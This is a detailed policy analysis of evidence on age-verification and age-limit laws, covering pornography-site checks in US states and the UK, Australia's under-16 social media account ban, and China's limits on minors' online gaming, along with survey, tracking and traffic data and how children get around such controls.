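Comscore does not track minors' devices, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence, starting with 18- to 24-year-olds, whose habits are presumably closest to teenagers'. This group cut its viewing by less than 25- to 44-year-olds did, apparently because more of them used VPNs. This suggests that the laws affect teenagers less than they affect most adults.

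The second clue suggests the opposite, that children may have been more likely than adults to stop viewing. On desktop and laptop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in households without them, and some of the viewing on a family computer is probably the children's.

Neither clue is strong. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in 22, and a gap as large as the second about one time in 38. Brown and colleagues compared many groups, so a few gaps of that size would not be surprising. Parents may also respond differently from other adults for reasons unrelated to what their children watch, and browsing on a family computer is weak evidence of what a teenager does on their own phone. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

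Ford is more confident that teenagers will get around the laws, because many already use VPNs to avoid school filters. The British surveys partly support that premise, but they found that only a minority of children had used a VPN for any purpose. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found significant VPN uptake among adults in some places, but no evidence of a corresponding increase among children.

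### Enforcement since the panel ended

The browsing data end in 2024, when noncompliant sites faced little risk of enforcement. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX. In July 2026, Texas's attorney general announced a ruling that locked the domain name of Motherless, a noncompliant site, according to the trade publication AVN (McGrady, 2026, *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance*).

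If every site in the top 25 complied and people responded in the same proportions as before, the fall in viewing would double to about 20%. If those who had moved to noncompliant sites stopped viewing instead of finding smaller sites, the fall would reach 40%. Both figures are optimistic, because heavy users who lost every easy substitute would have more reason to get a VPN.

Noncompliant sites remain easy to find. Pornhub told Louisiana officials that 24 of the top 30 results for "free porn" on three search engines in June 2026 led to sites without age checks. It asked the state to move the checks from websites to devices, and the attorney general refused, as Mckendry reports in *Murrill* (2026). Pornhub has a commercial interest in the argument because it loses visitors to those sites, but its count is consistent with the Georgia Tech researchers' findings.

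States have had less success holding websites responsible for visitors who mask their location. Utah began enforcing a new age-check law in November 2026 without its clause on VPNs (TechRadar, *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*). A federal judge had temporarily blocked that clause in a lawsuit by Pornhub (KSL, *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*). Later that month, a judge in Indiana dismissed the state's claim that Aylo had broken the law by failing to keep out VPN users (XBIZ, 2026, *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification*).

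## Traffic data and tracked devices in the United Kingdom

The American browsing panel tracked only adults. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom has tracked children's own devices since age checks became compulsory, and it also has traffic estimates for thousands of adult sites. But the law took effect across the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected region to compare it with.

### What the law requires

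Since January 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that publish their own pornography to use highly effective age assurance. In July 2025, similar duties took effect for services where users post the content, such as social media and many large pornography sites. These services must keep children away from pornography and from harmful content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

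Ofcom explains that the Act does not require a social media service that bans all these kinds of content to use highly effective age assurance, although the service must still protect children in other ways. Search engines must minimise children's exposure to this content but do not have to check ages. The largest effects should therefore appear on pornography sites.

### What the tracked children did

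Ofcom's tracking study ran from October 2025 to March 2026, after both stages had taken effect. Parents and children agreed to have monitoring software on the phones, tablets and computers the children used, and the researchers excluded devices that they found someone else was using. In a month, 8% of the 701 children visited a pornography service. The share rose with age, from 5% of 8- and 9-year-olds to 13% of 13- and 14-year-olds.

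A visit means that a site was open for at least one second, so the visitors include children who saw an age-check page and left. The children visited 257 services, of which 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British visitors and 121 were open to anyone. About half of the visitors went only to services with checks. The rest, 4% of the panel, reached at least one open service and probably saw pornography there.

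Ofcom found that 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds and that the median was five seconds. Ofcom suggests that many children were moving quickly between sites to find one they could use. If checks were turning children away, visits to services with checks should be shorter than visits to those without them. The table shows the average visit length, calculated from Ofcom's totals.

| Where the check appears | Services | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
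|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page until the visitor passes | 53 | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| After blurred images | 46 | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| After clear images | 17 | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| During a video | 2 | 111 | 55 min | 30 seconds |
| No check | 121 | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Visits to open services were about as short as visits to services that showed nothing before the check. On the two most visited open services, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41% on Pornhub. Short visits are therefore poor evidence that a check worked. Some short visits probably came from advertising windows that opened automatically, which Ofcom mentions as a possible reason for the many brief visits to one webcam site.

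Long visits are also ambiguous. About 15% of visits to Pornhub, or roughly ten, lasted more than two minutes, although the site showed only an age-check page to anyone who had not passed. Those children may have got past the check, or tried and failed. In February 2026 Pornhub stopped accepting new British users and added non-pornographic material to its landing page, which could have kept visitors there longer.

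XVideos, the most visited service, had age checks in Britain but kept operating without them in the American states. It showed clear images and asked for proof of age only when a visitor tried to play a video. Children spent almost seven hours there in total, and may have spent some of that time browsing before stopping at the age check.

Ofcom left out the heaviest user, a child who visited only seven sites, all devoted to drawn or animated pornography. None of these sites had an age check, so the largest single block of exposure in the study involved no circumvention. Including this child raises open services' share of the panel's time on pornography services from about a quarter to between half and two-thirds. The range is wide because figures in Ofcom's report imply two different totals for the child, about 16 hours and about 32.

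### Five children, before and after

Ofcom also ran a round of tracking before the July 2025 duties, and has since changed how it recruits and screens families. It does not compare the two panels as a whole, but it does compare five children who visited pornography services in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, and only one of them went there more than once in the second round.

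Four of the five visited more pornography services in the second round than in the first. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and used no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 services, including 25 minutes on one that had no check. Pornhub's check appears to have driven him to other services.

Five children are too few to support a rate. A larger problem is that the comparison includes only children who visited pornography sites in both rounds, which excludes any child who had stopped by the second. It can therefore show displacement but not cessation. The children were also at least four months older in the second round, at an age when interest in pornography is growing.

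The fall in visits to Pornhub is still large, and an entry page that shows no content is a plausible cause. But the regulator, Ofcom, has not decided whether Pornhub's checks meet the legal standard. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the site's owner, had complied with its duty to keep children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026).

### How children found open sites

Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% arrived directly from a search engine at least once, and about 30% of all arrivals came from searches. Google handled 88% of the related searches. One 14-year-old boy searched both for pornography and for a way to fool a face check, then switched between Google and pornography sites for 25 minutes. He encountered many age checks and ended up on a site without one.

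Ofcom then tested what a search returns to a logged-out user by counting the first-page results that led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors.

| Search engine | Subject of the search | Results leading to open sites | Searches with at least one open site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | Pornography | 33% | 90% |
| Google, May 2026 | Pornography and avoiding checks | 15% | 78% |
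| Bing, June 2026 | Pornography | 54% | 98% |
| Bing, June 2026 | Pornography and avoiding checks | 39% | 83% |

Ofcom warns against comparing the two search engines because it tested them differently. On both, a plain search for pornography returned more open sites than a search that mentioned avoiding checks. At Google's rate of 33%, someone who opened three results at random would have about a 70% chance of reaching at least one open site.

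The tests may exaggerate what some children see, because Google and Bing apply stricter settings to users they infer to be children. Ofcom's tracking software could not detect whether those settings were on. In July 2026 both companies agreed to work with Ofcom on making open sites harder to find, but neither had committed to a specific change.

### A third fewer visitors

Ofcom took its traffic figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people use websites and apps. The estimated number of daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third after the July 2025 duties took effect. Ofcom also followed 58 pornography services whose use of age checks had not changed since that summer. Visitor numbers fell sharply at those that had introduced checks, while the 17 that never did were broadly stable as a group.

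Ten of those 17 grew, by between 8% and 365%. The largest percentage increases were at services that started with very little traffic, but one service grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The sample probably understates growth at open sites, because Ofcom left out services that introduced checks later, including any that did so after gaining displaced users and attracting the regulator's attention. Since January 2026, the number of services with checks among the 100 most popular has fallen steadily as open ones have moved up the ranking.

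The number of visitors can fall by a third even if fewer than a third of people stopped watching, because the estimate counts someone who visits three sites in a day as three visitors. If that person now proves their age to one site and ignores the others, the total falls by two, although they may watch as much as before. The data also combine all ages, and most users of these sites are adults. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began.

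VPNs account for some of the fall too. Similarweb's data include people who turn on a VPN at the start of a browsing session but not those who were already connected, so someone who leaves a VPN running all day drops out of the British figures even if their habits haven't changed. In the American panel, which counted VPN sessions, total viewing time fell by only 8%. The two figures measure different things, and the largest British sites had all introduced checks, so the effect could be bigger in Britain, but it is unlikely to be four times as big.

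### Two pictures of VPN use

The number of people using VPN apps rose sharply when the duties took effect. Ofcom's first estimate showed a spike that then faded. After Ofcom switched data suppliers to Similarweb, its estimate showed a lasting increase, from 1.2 million daily users before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million in data extracted in May 2026.

A spike in VPN use that fades could mean that people tried a VPN and gave up, or that their curiosity passed, whereas a lasting increase suggests that many of them found a continuing use for it. Ofcom prefers the newer of the two estimates for its recency and because it comes from the same supplier as Ofcom's traffic data. That choice is reasonable, but it does not explain why the suppliers disagreed. Both estimates come from samples, and Similarweb's covers only mobile apps.

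An invented example shows how much this could affect the traffic figures. Suppose adult sites had 9 million daily visitors before the duties and 6 million afterwards, a fall of a third. If half of the additional million VPN users each visited one adult site a day without being counted, the true fall would be 28%. If each visited three a day, it would be 17%.

The VPN data do not show how old users are or why they use a VPN. In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months, and 3% said their child was using one more often. Parents may not know about their child's VPN use, but their answers give little sign that children accounted for most of the increase. A small share of children say they use a VPN to reach restricted material, which is consistent with the parents' answers.

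### Dating apps

Teenagers' use of the three most popular dating apps did not show a similar fall. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of them, the same share as in May. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app during the month, which suggests they were doing more than looking at an age-check page.

The samples were only 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so 12% in December represents about 14 people. With samples this small, the true share could have fallen or risen by seven percentage points. A fall by half is therefore possible, but the data rule out a near-total stop.

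Weak age checks could explain why so many teenagers were still on dating services. At first, three of the four services that Ofcom examined offered most users only facial age estimation. Two had no liveness detection, and several applied no challenge age. The services have since begun to add these safeguards.

They had also reported that fewer than 0.04% of the users who completed a check later turned out to be under 18. This figure counts only children whom other users reported or automated systems detected, so it could be low because services rarely look for children after the check, rather than because the check is accurate. The tracking data make the first explanation more likely.

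### Harmful content on social media

Ofcom looked for changes in what children saw on social media. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% in November and December, after the duties took effect. Ofcom's first statutory review of the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (October 2026), again found no significant change over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

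Like the surveys of filtered homes, these results would not show a fall in how often a child saw such material. More encouragingly, the share of children in the same survey who had seen something inappropriate online that upset or frightened them fell from 29% to 24%.

The measure also includes bullying, hateful posts and dangerous challenges. A service can check ages perfectly and still show these to a child if its moderators miss them or its algorithm recommends them. Children's survey answers suggest that the duties changed little. Among 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, 11% said they could no longer use something they had used before, and 16% said they saw less upsetting or inappropriate material.

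### Counting the children that age inference misses

One possible reason for the lack of change is that some services have not identified which users are children. Ofcom asked the four services in its sample that relied first on age inference how many users they applied their child protections to, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates, and Ofcom concluded that these services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

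Ofcom acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. Its own estimates include children who use a service without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Suppose 100 children use a service, 20 of them without logging in, and the service protects 60 accounts. It appears to have missed 40 children, but 20 of those were not logged in. Two of the four services said they keep sensitive material from anyone who is not logged in, so those 20 may have been protected too.

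Other errors make the models look better than they are. Many children have more than one account, and a service that protects two accounts belonging to the same child counts that child twice. A model that mistakes adults for children also raises the service's total, so the total can match the number of children with accounts even when the service has protected the wrong people. In the example, if ten of the 60 protected accounts belonged to adults and another ten were duplicates, the service would have protected only 40 of the 80 children who had accounts.

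A better test would use a sample of users whose ages researchers had established independently, and measure how many the model classified correctly and how long it took. Ofcom withheld the services' names and the size of the gaps, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the difference the flaw might explain. Ofcom told the services to replace or supplement age inference unless they could prove it was highly effective.

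### One service or the whole sector

Ofcom concludes that age checks on pornography sites work for individual services that follow its guidance, but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without checks. The evidence for individual services is weaker than this wording suggests. Traffic fell sharply on sites that introduced checks, but adults account for most of that fall, and a check that deters adults does not necessarily keep out determined teenagers. The evidence from children is limited to a fall in Pornhub visits among five of them and the short length of their visits to sites with checks, which was similar on sites without checks.

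The claim is also hard to disprove because it applies only to services that follow the guidance. When teenagers kept using dating apps that had checks, Ofcom attributed this to missing safeguards. Ofcom may well be right, but testing its explanation would require comparing children's access to services with and without those safeguards, and it has not published such a comparison.

Its conclusion may be too pessimistic for the sector as a whole. About half of the tracked children who visited pornography services visited only services with checks. If all of those children would otherwise have seen pornography there, and none got past a check, the checks halved the number who saw it that month. The effect would be smaller if some got through and larger if other children had stopped trying. No comparable figure exists for the period before the duties, so nobody can tell whether the effect was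 smaller or larger than half.

Displacement also explains only part of why children still reach pornography. Many of the open sites' users may have been there all along, and the 17 open sites that Ofcom followed did not grow much as a group while their competitors lost visitors. Users who never left an open site still have access because the site did not comply with the rules.

Small sites are much less likely to comply. Among roughly 200 popular services that Ofcom grouped by their earlier traffic, about 90% of the busiest had checks, compared with at most a quarter of the least busy. The checks are cheap, at a median of about six pence each for the services Ofcom examined. But a site that introduces them can lose visitors to competitors that have not, which costs more, especially for free sites that depend on advertising.

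Enforcement changes that calculation for the sites it reaches. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of them had responded by adding age checks or blocking British visitors. In September, Ofcom fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). But 88 services are less than half a percent of the roughly 20,000 that people in Britain use, so the overall effect depends on whether Ofcom can reach sites as they become popular.

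### Checking for 16 instead of 18

In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, with the rules expected to take effect in spring 2027. Ofcom has ruled out age inference for this purpose, because it works only after a child has joined. In a June 2026 letter for Ofcom, Griffiths (2026) expected age checks at 16 to be technically feasible, but with fewer methods available than at 18.

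Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed in October. Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*, lists the four methods Ofcom found could work: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank-based checks and facial age estimation. The list omits credit cards, mobile operator records and email-based estimation, although all three can establish that someone is 18. Ofcom also rejected parental consent, citing evidence that some parents give a false age to help their children get around restrictions.

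Facial age estimation needs a large safety margin for teenagers. Geist, a Canadian law professor who criticises his own government's plan for a similar ban, notes that even the best algorithms are off by nearly two years for this group. Ofcom therefore expects the challenge age to be above 18, although the legal limit would be 16.

If the average error is two years and the errors follow a normal curve, about 34% of 15-year-olds would pass a threshold of 16 on a single try. A challenge age of 19 would cut that to about 5%, but it would also turn away nearly nine in ten 16-year-olds and about eight in ten 17-year-olds, whom the law would allow in. Most of those turned away would then need another method, which Ofcom expects to be photo ID. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults would have to prove their age too.

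A 16-year-old without a passport or another suitable document could be locked out of services they are old enough to use, which would give some teenagers a reason to borrow an older person's account or ID. A survey that asked only whether they had got around an age check would count these cases as failures of the ban.

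## Australia's under-16 account ban, measured before and after

Australia already has an age limit of 16 like the one Britain plans, and its online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same children before and after the limit took effect. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The duty falls only on the companies, so children who keep an account and their parents face no penalty.

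eSafety considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in.

There is no fixed list of reasonable steps. eSafety's March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), explains that a platform does not break the law merely because some under-16s still have accounts. eSafety must show that the platform lacked appropriate systems, and in court a judge decides what was reasonable. eSafety's guidance tells platforms not to rely on self-declaration alone, and to use a stronger check if they have reason to doubt the result of a weaker one.

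### What happened to children's accounts

To evaluate the law, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026. The before-and-after figures come from the 803 children who were still under 16.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children with their own account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used at least one of them in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

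Of every 100 children who had an account before the ban, about 71 still had one at the follow-up. Another 19 were using the platforms without an account of their own, and six had not used any of them in the past four weeks. The other four gave unclear answers or fall within rounding. Of all the children, 5% had an account at the follow-up but not before the ban.

The law took effect nationwide, so there is no comparison group. The children were about four months older at the follow-up, and more of them would probably have opened accounts by then without the law. Its effect may therefore be somewhat larger than ten percentage points.

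All these figures rely on what children reported. The Social Research Centre, which ran the survey, also collects tracking data from some participants' smartphones, according to its technical report, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). These data could be used to check participants' answers. Keeping participants in the study may be harder, because just over half of the pairs in the follow-up came from an opt-in panel, and the Centre expected only 8% of that panel's original participants to still be answering after two years.

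### Why 4.7 million removals changed so little

Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15. If the survey represents them well, about a million had an account before the ban, and about 360,000 had at least one shut down because of it. That would be about 13 removed or restricted accounts for each affected child. The number of children with any account would have fallen by only about 200,000.

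Most of the 4.7 million accounts were therefore probably not in use by children of this age. eSafety points out that the figure counts accounts rather than people, and many children have several. It includes inactive accounts, which platforms had to remove because a child could otherwise have switched to one. Where one login opens several platforms, the company may also have restricted access to a platform the child had never tried to use. Some of the accounts presumably belonged to children under 10.

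### Why parents reported a larger fall

eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), a survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February, found a fall nearly twice as large as the one children reported. The table gives the share of all children with an account.

| Platform | Children's reports: before | Children's reports: after | Parents' reports: before | Parents' reports: after |
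|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 36.5% | 17.7% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 18.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 8.8% |
| **Any of the ten** | **52.4%** | **42.1%** | **49.7%** | **31.3%** |

Some parents probably thought their child had lost an account that the child still had. In the evaluation, the share of child users whose parents did not know they used social media rose from 23% before the ban to 33% afterwards. Some children may also have regained accounts between the parents' survey and the follow-up. The children's figures are more reliable because they compare the same children's answers at two points instead of relying on parents' memories.

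The widely quoted finding that seven in ten children kept their accounts comes from the parents' survey and covers only children who already had an account on a particular platform. The share who kept it was between 64% and 69% on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, and 49% on YouTube. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives the figure as seven in ten "underage children", which readers could take to mean all children under 16.

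### Never asked, or determined to stay

eSafety asked why children still had accounts. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 66.8% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% | not an option |
| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | 23.7% |
| The child got round the limit another way, such as with a disguise or someone else's ID | 12.0% | 23.3% |
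| A parent helped | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% | 6.7% |

The last four reasons involve deliberately evading the limit after the platform tried to enforce it, or getting help to do so. Between 12% and 39% of the children who still had accounts gave at least one of these reasons, depending on how many children gave several. That is between 5% and 16% of all children, not counting false birth dates. Disguises and borrowed IDs alone account for about 5%, close to the British estimates for spoofing.

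False birth dates are as hard to classify here as in the British surveys, because platforms should not be relying on stated birth dates alone. A child may also have given the false date before the law existed. eSafety gives the example of Jessie, who joined a platform at 12 by claiming to be 14. When the ban began, Jessie was 14 but the platform had Jessie's age recorded as 16, so Jessie kept the account without doing anything.

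A child with several accounts could give a different reason for each, so the 50% does not mean that platforms left half of all accounts unchecked. The share of children who said they had not been asked ranged from 28% on Facebook to 49% on YouTube. eSafety acknowledges that platforms may need time to detect a child who has claimed to be older.

Weak enforcement explains more of the retained accounts than determined evasion does, but that could change if enforcement improves. eSafety suggests that children had little need for VPNs and so few used them. The 7% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many would use one if every platform checked ages properly.

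### How platforms let children through

eSafety's compliance update describes checks that gave children several chances to pass. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. Some of these invitations led 14- and 15-year-olds to facial age estimation, which is least reliable near the limit.

Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old has the one-in-six chance of passing estimated earlier, allowing ten independent attempts instead of five would raise the chance of passing at least once from 60% to 84%. The increase would be smaller if the check tended to give the same child the same result each time. The platform is responsible for this failure, because the child used their own face and deceived nobody.

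Most platforms did not use a third-party age check at sign-up or soon afterwards. Some age inference models took months to flag a likely child. When a child entered an under-16 birth date, some platforms blocked them for only a few hours, after which they could try an older one. Parents who reported their own child's account sometimes had to prove the relationship, for instance with a lawyer's letter.

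Other platforms did better, which suggests tighter enforcement was possible. Some logged out every Australian user and required an age check to get back in. Others limited the number of attempts after eSafety raised the matter.

eSafety does not name the platforms, and it describes these practices as concerns rather than proof that anyone broke the law. It also enforces the law it is evaluating, which gives it a reason to blame the companies. It did have Stanford University's Social Media Lab and an academic advisory group review the evaluation, and other surveys also suggest that many children never faced a check.

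### Later surveys

A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, seven months after the ban began. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 60 of them (44%) recalled a request to verify their age, 57 had lost an account and 105 (77%) had kept or created one. The last two groups total 162, 26 more than the number surveyed, so at least 26 teenagers had lost one account but kept or created another. Daily social media use in the 2026 group was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024, before the ban.

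A commercial survey by the research company Pureprofile also found limited checking. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and that close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. That would be about 15% of all children.

A study of 408 adolescents in the *British Medical Journal* found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports that many used their own accounts, while others used alternative or shared ones. The figure therefore measures use, and is comparable with eSafety's 81.5% rather than its 42.1%. Experts quoted in *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey, 2026) argue that the law should be judged over years because it aims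 to shape future behaviour. This is reasonable, since keeping a 10-year-old from joining may be easier than removing a 15-year-old whose friends are already there.

### Moves to other services

Some children began using services outside the ban, but the evidence that the ban caused this is weak. In eSafety's evaluation, the share of children who had used Pinterest in the past four weeks rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share who had used BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although eSafety considers Reddit covered by the ban. Use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly.

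The share of children who messaged or called people online every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, while the share who played games online daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. About 18% of all children had an account shut down, and nearly two-thirds of that group would have had to start messaging or calling daily to explain the whole rise in messaging. Their friends may also have followed them to messaging apps.

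However, children reported using social media as often as before. Girls reported messaging more without using social media less, so messaging seems to have added to their social media use rather than replaced it. The timing of the surveys may also have affected messaging, because the first ran into the summer holidays and the second took place during the school year. eSafety gives this as a possible reason for an increase in homework.

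### Losing a teenager's protections

A child who stays on the same platform may be less safe than before. A platform can limit messages from strangers, filter content and let a parent supervise a 14-year-old's account, but these protections depend on the age it has recorded. Before the ban, a 14-year-old could give their real age and keep the account, but now giving their real age means losing the account.

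In another of eSafety's examples, Jackie is 14 and had given a platform the correct age. Shortly before the ban, the platform invited Jackie to take a face scan, which estimated Jackie's age as 16, and then replaced the correct age with that estimate. Jackie may still get the protections meant for 16- and 17-year-olds, but will lose them two years early. A child who passes as an adult can lose all of these protections immediately.

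About 8% of all the children in the evaluation still had an account because a check got their age wrong. This figure doesn't show how many of them lost protections, because some had probably claimed to be older all along. The parents' survey did not cover whether children had given their real age when they signed up.

A hypothetical example shows why the number matters. Of the 100 children who had accounts, six stopped using the platforms, 71 kept accounts and 19 switched to viewing without one. The example assumes that all 100 had faced the same amount of harm, and that 20 of the 71 went from a correct age to a false one. If viewing without an account is as harmful as before, the ban's whole benefit comes from the six who stopped, and it would disappear if the false age made the other 20 children's use 30% more harmful (20 × 0.3 = 6). If viewing without an account is only half as harmful,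 the 19 who switched raise the benefit from 6 to 15.5, and the false age would have to make the 20 children's use about 78% more harmful to cancel it.

Viewing without an account removes some risks, because a signed-out child generally can't post or exchange private messages. One child told eSafety, "Now I can only view as a guest, which is limited." But parental controls attached to the account no longer apply, and the platform may not identify the viewer as a child. If it doesn't, it can protect the child only by applying the same protections to everyone who is signed out.

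Parents may also supervise less if they believe the ban has worked. Their awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Another explanation, from eSafety, is that publicity before the ban may have made parents unusually attentive when they first answered.

eSafety received about as many cyberbullying and image-based abuse complaints involving under-16s' accounts in January and February 2026 as a year earlier, so the complaints show no clear benefit or harm from the ban. eSafety does not tell platforms when a complaint comes from a child with a banned account, because children who fear losing their accounts might not ask for help.

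### The government's and platforms' replies

The government blames the platforms. In June, when it announced plans to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were "still too many children on social media" (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). The bill would also let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026).

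After the evaluation came out, the government likened the law to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). A drinking age can change what people regard as normal even though some teenagers still drink. eSafety's survey shows early signs of this. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. But actual use fell by only four percentage points, and shops enforce a drinking age by asking young customers for ID.

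Enforcement has been slow. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on any action by mid-2026. The investigations were still under way at the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said eSafety was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services, but it had not yet filed the case, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

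Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, are also challenging the law in the High Court, which heard their cases in November. They argue that the ban restricts political communication. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Wells replied that the government was defending children's right to be free from harm.

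Meta says it is complying and that by August it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. It uses AI to scan posts and profiles for clues that a user is under 16, such as birthday parties or school grades. Its main complaint is that platforms are removing teenagers inconsistently, and it wants app stores or operating systems to supply a single age signal that every app can use. Apple already offers apps the age range of a device's user. eSafety found that some platforms had declined to use it or were still deciding, including some that had spent years calling for app stores to do more.

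## Server records and exclusion registers in gaming and gambling

Social media platforms in Australia often have to guess who holds an account, but Chinese games companies must establish each player's real identity. Licensed gambling sites in several countries check customers against a national register of people who have asked to be excluded. The gaming and gambling controls apply to a person instead of an account, so opening a second account should not defeat them. China's government imposed the gaming limits on children, whereas gamblers put themselves on the register.

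### China's playtime limits

From November 2019, China allowed under-18s to play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on a public holiday, and never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Game companies had to verify players' identities, record their ages and cut off minors who reached the limit. In September 2021 the government restricted minors to playing only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a week without public holidays, this cut the maximum from ten and a half hours to three.

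Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*. They used playtime records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after. The researchers classed a player profile as heavy in a given week if it played for more than four hours a day on six days. No minor who kept to the limits could have reached that level, so full compliance would have removed every child from the heavy group.

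Heavy play did not fall after the rule. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily before it and 0.88% after it, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play increased more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same period, so the rise does not suggest that the rule backfired. The researchers also found no reduction among 10,000 profiles that had played in each of the 22 weeks, including any that later appeared to be abroad, as a VPN user would.

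Zendle and colleagues think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. But their data would have shown little effect even if the rule had worked perfectly, because the records contain no ages and most players are adults. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in China in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy profiles and the rule had stopped all of them, the heavy share would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%.

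The researchers had decided in advance that a change would matter in practice only if it doubled the odds of heavy play. For an equivalent fall, a halving, minors would have had to be about half of all heavy players. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule took effect, so the share of minors may have been higher before. But even if minors had been 20% of heavy players, the heavy share would have fallen only to 0.62%, and individual weeks often differed by more than that drop.

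A later, non-preregistered check of the 2021 rule has the same weakness. Heavy play rose from 0.44% of profiles in the 11 weeks before the change to 0.59% in the 11 weeks after. The earlier period included the school summer holidays, when children have more time to play, so the rise suggests that adults dominate these records.

The records also come mostly from mobile games by small companies. Tencent reports that it enforces the limits, but many small developers may lack the means to verify identities, so a child whom Tencent cut off could have moved to one of their games. Heavy play could then have fallen at the largest companies while holding steady in Unity's records. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether noncompliance by companies, evasion by players, both or neither explains the result.

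### Borrowed adults in China, and South Korea's curfew

A Chinese child who wants to play for longer needs an adult's identity, which is harder to get than a false birth date. Zendle and colleagues describe adults sharing their login details as a known loophole. If a parent and child use the same account, their combined hours may look like those of one heavy adult player. Zendle and colleagues found no sign that children were opening extra accounts. Installations fell from 1.40 billion in the 11 weeks before the rule to 1.30 billion in the 11 weeks after, but children can borrow an existing account without opening a new one.

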